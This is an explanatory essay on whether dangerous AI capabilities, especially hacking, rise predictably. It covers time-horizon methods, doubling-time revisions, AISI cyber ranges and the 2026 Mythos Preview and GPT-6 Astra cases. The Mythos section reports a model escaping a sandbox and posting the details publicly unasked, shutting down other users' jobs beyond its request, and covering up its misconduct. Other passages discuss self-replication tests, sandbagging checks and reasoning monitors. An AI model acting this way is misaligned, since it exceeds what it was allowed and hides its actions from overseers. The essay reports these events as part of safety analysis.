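The steps in a real attack are often not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. If every step relies on the same skill, a model may complete the whole attack on 90 per cent of networks and fail every step on the other 10 per cent. Its average success rate at each step is 90 per cent, and its chance of completing the attack is also 90 per cent, rather than the 3 per cent that independence would imply.

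Recovery from mistakes matters just as much. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, then learns to notice a failure and try once more with the same chance of success. Its reliability per step rises to 99 per cent, and its chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3 to 72 per cent. A test that allowed only one try at each step would show no change, because the model is no better on the first try.

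On the other hand, one error can lead to more. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task in which a model looks up numbers in a list and keeps a running total. Even the best of the models they first tested, which was almost perfect on the first step, had less than a 50 per cent chance of an error-free run after 15 turns. When they inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later, and larger models were not immune. (If a single error already ends the task, this makes no difference to the result; it matters when a model could otherwise recover.)

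Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not execute even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, could execute more than 100. Anyone who had projected R1's limit from V3's results would have guessed far too low. Sinha and colleagues caution that success at their artificial task is necessary, but not sufficient, for success at long real-world tasks.

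Measurements on more varied tasks give the simple formula partial support. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under that rule, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so a 50 per cent chance of success becomes 25 per cent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that success fell with length as expected under a constant failure rate in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight showed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. A tester who tried only shorter tasks would see no sign of the failures beyond that length, and might not notice when a new model could reliably complete tasks as long as a real attack.

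A curve of success against task length cannot settle whether the risk of failure changes during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a risk that falls as a task goes on. Running each task more than once provides more information. A success rate of 50 per cent could mean that a model has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half the tasks and never the rest. If each task were run twice, the first model would succeed both times on about 25 per cent of tasks, and the second on 50 per cent. This matters for safety testing because the second model could dependably break into half of all targets, while the first would be an unreliable attacker.

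Using repeated runs from METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the risk falls during a task. For the five strongest models in the older of two data sets, the results suggested that the risk was neither constant nor falling, but this depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Results from the newer set were less clear. Alternatively, as tasks get longer, their difficulty for AI might increase faster than the time humans need to complete them. To tell these explanations apart, Zhao proposes running models repeatedly on the same task cut off at several points.

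There have still been too few full attempts at realistic attacks to test well whether steps succeed independently of one another. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a 32-step cyber range, a simulated network for complete attacks. Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. If a failed step ends the attempt, a model with a constant 97.6 per cent chance of success at each step would have the same average and finish 46 per cent of the time. Ten attempts are too few to reliably distinguish that rate from the observed 30 per cent.

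## Do dangerous-capability scores rise gradually across model generations?

The case for adequate warning is that dangerous abilities grow steadily enough for a developer that tests every few months to catch them on the way up. The best public evidence for this comes from AISI, which has tested more than 30 frontier models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025 and tracks the best result up to each date:

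| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (late 2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD holders | 40% below them (2022) | 60% above them (2025) |

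In most of these tests, each model attempted each task ten times. Apprentice-level hacking tasks suit someone with one to three years of professional experience. The self-replication tasks are simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as passing a financial company's identity checks and buying time on a cloud service. The figures cover 11 of the 20 self-replication tests. For biology, AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique, and compared the models with people who had PhDs or equivalent experience. These experts scored 38 per cent, so the best models' scores rose from about 23 to about 61 per cent.

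The first and last scores in a series would be the same whether the rise was gradual or came in a single leap, so the dates of the milestones in between are better evidence, at least in biology. Models first beat the experts on the open-ended questions in early 2024 and on troubleshooting failed experiments in mid-2024. They wrote the first workable laboratory protocols in late 2024 and overtook experts at troubleshooting from photographs in mid-2025. AISI also found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Several companies added biological safeguards in 2025, a year or more after the first of these results, which is roughly how evaluating models before deployment is supposed to work.

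AISI cautions that its results "should not be read as a forecast" and that it may be underestimating what the models can do. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted the score at the original release date, which makes the early models look better than they were at the time and progress look slower than it was. AISI plans regular editions, but in October 2026 its home page still linked to the first one.

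### How a time horizon is estimated

Percentage scores are hard to compare over many years, because testers have to replace tests that have become too easy with harder ones. A time horizon partly avoids this problem. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent.

To estimate one, testers first time skilled people on a large set of tasks, or ask experts how long each task would take. They then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its success to the human time:

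$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{b}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $H$ is the 50 per cent horizon, and $b$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $b$ is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model with a four-hour horizon then has even odds on a four-hour task, two to one on a two-hour task and four to one on a one-hour task. Four to one is an 80 per cent chance, so the model's 80 per cent horizon is one hour. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works, which may be only minutes.

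Finally, the testers fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time and report how long the horizon takes to double. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an introduction to the method, reports that growth is exponential at both success rates, although the horizons are shorter at 80 per cent.

METR, which developed the method, first reported in March 2025 that the horizon on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

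Time horizons are meaningful only to the extent that how long a task takes humans reflects how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that this relationship is a straight line. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from measuring progress in human time. This effect can't explain the growth since then, because outside that range difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time.

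### The revisions of the doubling time

AISI applies the same method to hacking. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends, and that it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

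The difference between 8 and 4.7 months becomes large over a few years. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes on hacking tasks. Getting from there to eight hours takes almost five doublings. At 8 months each, models would reach eight hours around the end of 2028, and at 4.7 months each, in August 2027. Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in the spring of 2026, solved all six of the tasks in the set that were estimated to take eight hours or more, every time it tried. (Other models from late 2025 may have had longer horizons than Sonnet 4.5, in which case a forecast that started from them would have missed by less.)

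Leaving out any single model changes the estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software tasks, which AISI did not choose, give 4.2 months for the same period and success rate. The acceleration before Mythos Preview therefore looks real. The position of the newest models is much less certain because it depends on those six long tasks, and AISI had timed human experts on only a few of them. Across the whole set, AISI had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also capped the computing each model could use per task, which keeps models comparable but understates what they can do.

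Changing the tasks can change the measured rate of progress even if the models stay the same. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates, having enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

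### Abrupt changes inside a smooth average

Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that smooth averages can conceal sudden changes on single tasks. For example, models might fail each of 100 hacking tasks every time until some date, then solve it every time. If models start solving one more task every two weeks, the average rises by two points a month, which is about the pace of AISI's apprentice-level results. A company with the weakness that the 60th task exploits would be exposed to the first model that solves it, after being safe from earlier ones.

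AISI's figures contain signs of this unevenness. Models' advice on photographs of experiments was far worse than a PhD student's until shortly before mid-2025, when it became better than the experts'. The average for self-replication also combines very different results. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access. A model would need all of these skills to escape. Suppose the tests of keeping access make up a quarter of the total, and a new model's success rate on them is 80 per cent, up from 20. The average would rise by 15 points, which would look unremarkable in a series that has already climbed by 55, even though the model would have overcome one of the main remaining obstacles.

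The smooth averages are still reasonable evidence of how fast general skill is growing. They also give some idea of how many more tasks models will be able to do in the coming year, but they are poor evidence about which tasks will come next.

### Gains above the top of the scale

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. AISI's hacking set is almost saturated. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI says that without its cap on computing, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon.

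A perfect score on six tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that could reliably solve only 61 per cent of all tasks of that kind would still have a 5 per cent chance of solving all six in a random sample. Nor does a perfect score put an upper limit on ability, because a model able to do a month's work would get the same score as one able to do two days' work. When scores level off near the maximum, the largest gains in the series may therefore go unmeasured.

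METR had the same problem in early 2026. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, compared with a little over 5 hours for Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months earlier. But Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test was nearly saturated and that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every 131 days, Opus 4.6 would have reached about 8 hours. The data therefore fit no progress, ordinary progress, or more than three doublings in under three months, so a tester could not have told whether this was a capability jump.

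Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR's November update added many. They are expensive to calibrate because skilled people must be paid to work for days or weeks on each one. Many of the longest human projects also have no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scores on tests like these have plenty of room to rise, but there is not yet a long enough series of results to show a trend.

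### A smooth curve that gets steeper

A steady doubling time is already exponential growth, and there is evidence that the doubling time has been getting shorter. The research group Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. These included METR's time horizon and Epoch's own capability index, which statistically combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

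Anthropic keeps an internal version of this index for its own models. METR used it, with Anthropic's permission, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Because the index tracks successive models from one company, changes of developer cannot explain the acceleration. However, it measures general ability rather than biology or hacking, and outsiders can't check much of the evidence for the finding because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

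METR thinks AI's own contribution to research is probably the main cause of the faster pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains what that would require in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If computing power grows as before, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, and so must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model that treats the two as equally important, the rate of discovery is proportional to

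$$\sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing}}$$

Increasing the rate two to three times with the same computing power would take four to nine times as much effective labour. Better AI could supply more of that labour and speed up the next round. But new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI's contribution would have to keep growing to sustain the new pace.

Anthropic treats such an acceleration as a danger sign in itself. Its current policy includes a threshold that is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon meet this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. A growth rate gives a slow warning, because it takes several more models to tell a lasting acceleration from one unusually good model.

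### Continuous progress and forecastable progress

Progress can be continuous even if its speed can't be forecast, though the two claims are easy to confuse. Each new model may be only moderately better than the last, yet people may not know well in advance when models will reach a given level.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonable arguments that a huge expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, would push METR's horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Companies did scale up this training, and several built models much bigger than GPT-4, but the horizon did not reach eight hours and there were no very large jumps. This is good evidence for continuity, since a plausible cause of a jump did not produce one. In the same data, however, the horizon's doubling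 time fell from around 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

The choice of which past years to extrapolate makes a large difference. In January 2026 a forecaster could start from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a horizon of 5.3 hours, and use any of three doubling times that METR had just published. A year after that release, they give these horizons:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
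|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

All three are smooth exponentials that fit the past tolerably well. The November 2026 result, about a working week, is closest to the middle one, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again by then. Always trusting the most recent trend would have led to a large overestimate. Overestimating is the better mistake for safety planning, but a developer who acted on that estimate would have imposed months of unnecessary restrictions.

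Cotra, an expert on this measure, also made a public forecast. In mid-January, allowing for some acceleration, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March she thought this much too conservative, and by November models had reached roughly 40 hours.

The cost of a wrong doubling time depends on how far ahead someone has to look. If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of $d_1$ months and the true one is $d_2$, then after $m$ months the forecast will be too low by

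$$m\left(\frac{1}{d_2} - \frac{1}{d_1}\right) \text{ doublings}$$

AISI has published two estimates of how quickly the time horizon for hacking doubles. If a planner assumes 8 months and the true figure is 4.7, the horizon will be only 20 per cent longer than expected after three months, but more than four times as long after two years. A developer that tests every quarter and can switch on prepared safeguards within weeks therefore mostly needs progress to be smooth. A developer that has to rebuild its security to protect model weights, which may take years, also needs a forecast, and forecasts have a much worse record than the assumption that progress is smooth.

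Even if the growth rate is correct, the current level is uncertain. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10 per cent. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same proportion, the whole line moves up but its slope stays the same. For a safety threshold, the level matters as much as the slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months of progress at the latest rate.

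There is also a dispute about whether benchmark horizons carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that extrapolated 80 per cent horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The horizons Naam criticises were reconstructed from capability indexes, so the mismatch is partly a failure of those reconstructions. It still suggests that dates predicted from benchmark trends may be too early for messy work with no clear test of success, which includes much of laboratory biology. Hacking is more like the benchmark tasks, because an attacker can usually check at once whether an attempt has worked.

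For people outside the companies, the useful warning period is the time between a closed model gaining an ability and a downloadable model matching it. For hacking, AISI measured this gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for more recent models. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the more recent gap would give hospitals and other potential targets about one doubling, or one and a half at most, to prepare.

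## What happened when models outran the trend in 2026?

Two models in 2026 were much more capable than earlier results had suggested. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. OpenAI first wrote publicly on August 7 about Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. In both cases the most alarming gains were in hacking, and the developer found them before offering the model to the general public.

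### Six weeks inside Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic normally let staff use a new version once tests during training looked satisfactory. This time, it first withheld the tools that would let the model act on company systems and gave a team 24 hours to look for signs of misalignment. The team ran about a dozen quick checks. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, for example, and others checked whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and wider internal use began on February 24.

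The checks missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of the escape on obscure public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down every other user's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful.

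Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first used them. Its automated tests could not imitate the very long working sessions in which the problems arose, and a 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Tests could also miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of the model covering up its own misconduct in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Even at a rate of one in a million, a trial of 100,000 sessions would have less than a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one case.

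The hacking ability was easier to find, though the standard tests were little help. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges Anthropic used from Cybench, a public benchmark, on every attempt, so the benchmark could not measure the full extent of its ability. Work on real software was more informative. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, in a test version of the browser without some of its usual protections. Almost all its successes relied on the same two flaws, but it still beat earlier models after Anthropic removed those flaws. It also found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

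Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The company's policy did not require this. It had no cybersecurity threshold, and its thresholds for biology and automated research would not have prevented a public release, so a different management could have followed the same policy and sold the model to everyone.

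### Anthropic's capability index

Mythos Preview's general ability also rose faster than before. Anthropic measures this with its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. The statistical method behind it, item response theory, comes from school testing. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's expected score depends on the distance between its ability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$:

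$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $a$ describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. If $a$ is 1, a model level with the benchmark scores 50 per cent and a model one unit above it scores 73 per cent. Far above the benchmark, a one-unit improvement raises the score much less, from 95 per cent at three units above to 98 per cent at four. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks lay below Mythos Preview's level, so the error bars on the model's index score are wide.

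To check for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to its best models up to a break point and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio depends heavily on where the break goes. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The higher ratio comes almost entirely from a two-month gap between two models, so releasing either one a few weeks later would have changed it a lot.

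The distance above the old trend line is a steadier measure. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. However, Anthropic introduced this way of tracking progress with Mythos Preview and fitted the line to past models after the new one existed. The line therefore shows that the gain was unusual, but nobody could have used it to forecast the gain.

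### Was AI speeding up its own development?

A slope ratio near or above 2 might suggest that a model had reached the policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

The company's most direct evidence is that staff who made the main advances told interviewers they had done so without much help from AI. The company calls this the part of its case it can least substantiate in public, because the advances are secret, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. It also points out that the slope reflects any help earlier models gave in building Mythos Preview, so even a rise caused by AI would be little evidence of what Mythos Preview itself could contribute to research. When staff claimed that the new model had made a major discovery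 on its own, its contribution usually turned out to be smaller on inspection. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

The remaining argument rests on arithmetic and is easier to dispute. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Under Cotra's square-root formula, four times the effective labour would double the rate of progress, which is exactly the threshold. Anthropic thinks a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold. If progress grows as a power of labour, this implies an exponent of about 0.19 instead of 0.5, and a fourfold gain would speed up progress by only about 30 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain would speed it up by about 75 per cent. Staff guesses about their own productivity are also unreliable, so this argument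 leaves the question fairly open.

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, or less than a month ahead. Opus 4.7 was most likely closer to the trend because it is a smaller model. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of models larger than the Opus line. Introducing a larger class produces a one-time gain, while each existing class can keep improving at its old pace. The result fits Anthropic's view that a specific advance had lifted Mythos Preview, rather than a sudden speedup across its research.

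But the two models came out too close together for Opus 4.7 to show what Mythos Preview would contribute to later research. Anthropic may have been right in April, but METR's October assessment suggests that within months it was wrong to take Opus 4.7 as proof that the old trend was back.

### Seven months ahead in hacking

Neither the general index nor Anthropic's policy measures danger from hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, on which the best models' scores had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

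The trend pointed to Mythos Preview's level of capability arriving in about November 2026, with a plausible range of July 2026 to May 2027. The model reached that level in April 2026. Even using the earliest date in that range, this is a capability jump, because the gain over Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier, included at least three months of progress beyond the trend.

Several people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes part of this dispute to people confusing an early internal version, which was close to GPT-5.5, with the much stronger version that partners received in April. Some of the benchmarks people used to compare the models were also nearly saturated, so they could not have shown a large difference.

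Epoch AI's finding is mostly about exploiting flaws that somebody has already identified, because that is what most of the benchmarks measure. An attacker also needs to find flaws, and there was no public, unsaturated benchmark for that skill. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations rose to 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Better models may not explain all of this rise, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

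The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer program, had already been using other AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one more, of low severity. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. If so, part of the danger had built up gradually in models already on sale, and the jump was in turning flaws into attacks.

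### Six more steps or three complete attacks

AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its 32-step cyber range. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

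In the same runs, completing six more steps out of 32 looks like good but ordinary progress for one model generation, while going from no complete attacks to three in ten looks like a new ability. Such a jump is expected when only a finished attack counts and many steps have to go right. A developer with a threshold of, say, 25 steps would have seen a model approaching it, but one whose threshold was a single complete attack would have gone straight from zero to crossing it.

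With so few attempts, the average is also the better evidence. If Opus 4.6 had been just as good as Mythos Preview, and three of their twenty attempts had succeeded, all three would have fallen to Mythos Preview by luck about one time in ten. GPT-5.5 finished the range in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and it scored 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level tasks against 68.6 for Mythos Preview. On these results nobody could have told the two models apart. (A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones six times out of ten, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports.)

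The network in The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, with nobody watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. It expected ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and began building harder ones.

The restricted release gave defenders a short head start. By June, GPT-5.5 had been public long enough for sceptics to note that no catastrophe had followed. On June 9 Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking. When one company holds back a model, others may be only months behind, so the benefit depends on how many flaws defenders can fix in that time.

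### How OpenAI found out about Astra

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking. A model reaches the Critical level in OpenAI's framework if it can, without human guidance, either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The framework includes no forecast of when a model will reach this level.

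On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the level above High in cybersecurity. It had first treated a model as High six months earlier. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day, along with a pause in some internal work.

Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had given some warning. In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the security company Irregular had found that the model could already find and exploit unknown flaws in several real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also listed the model's remaining limits, chiefly with well-protected targets and long operations that require a consistent plan. A careful reader could have guessed which obstacles the next model would have to overcome, but not that one release would go so far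 towards overcoming them.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws. Astra scored 39 per cent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score was more useful because it left room to measure improvement and was still far better than GPT-5.6 Sol's. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led trials, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

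### How far ahead of its predecessor was it?

Irregular tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of tasks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (long, multi-stage operations) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
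| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Short tasks on evading detection | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber consists of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The gain was uneven. Astra did more than twice as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on long operations but no better at evading detection, a skill that matters a good deal when attacking a defended network.

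FrontierCyber's difficulty levels are fairly poor predictions of how hard models will find the challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Astra scored zero at the elite level, so it had limits, but it would be risky to assume we know how much models must improve to reach that level.

The size of the jump also depends on which earlier model Astra is compared with. On CyScenarioBench, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 29.2 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 36.7, according to figures that Epoch AI collected in June. If the benchmark has not changed since, Astra was 32 points ahead of OpenAI's previous model but about 22 ahead of Mythos 5, the best earlier result from any company. The jump was therefore a bigger surprise to OpenAI's staff than to someone following the whole industry, although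 22 points in about three months is still a large gain.

Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's conclusion, because the Critical threshold concerns "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but whether such successes amount to "many" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI took the more cautious reading, even though doing so hurt the company.

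### The delay and the terms of release

Dangerous-capability tests caused only part of the delay. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to isolate its systems better. It then held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. The test results of early August led to the pause in internal work and a further delay while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against misuse.

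By September 1, less than four weeks after its first warning, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had further filters to catch some of the rest. Other monitors read the model's reasoning and stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI also began requiring new models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, much like Anthropic's 24-hour review.

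The public would get the model without most of its advanced hacking ability. A small group of testers would get that ability first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives defenders OpenAI models with looser safeguards for authorised security work. Those safeguards can still be strict. When OpenAI introduced the programme in August, the programme's version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 2 per cent of requests for the most advanced kinds of work, while a specialised model in a more restricted tier answered 95 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

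### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range meant to be much harder than The Last Ones. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended defensive practices. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute did not deliberately include a way in, so a model has to find one that the designers missed.

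AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both Astra models had taken over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

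These results are much stronger than the three successes in ten that caused such concern in April. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have only a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in computing for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models have perfect scores, so only time and cost distinguish them, and the newer version cut both by more than 60 per cent.

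AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". This was the clearest failed forecast in either case, even though AISI's staff measure these abilities professionally and had watched them accelerate all year. The range went from impossible to solved between one model and the next. AISI could not have drawn a trend from it, because a trend requires some models that succeed part of the time.

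The result may not hold outside the test, for several reasons. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary users could not have got the same result. No security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

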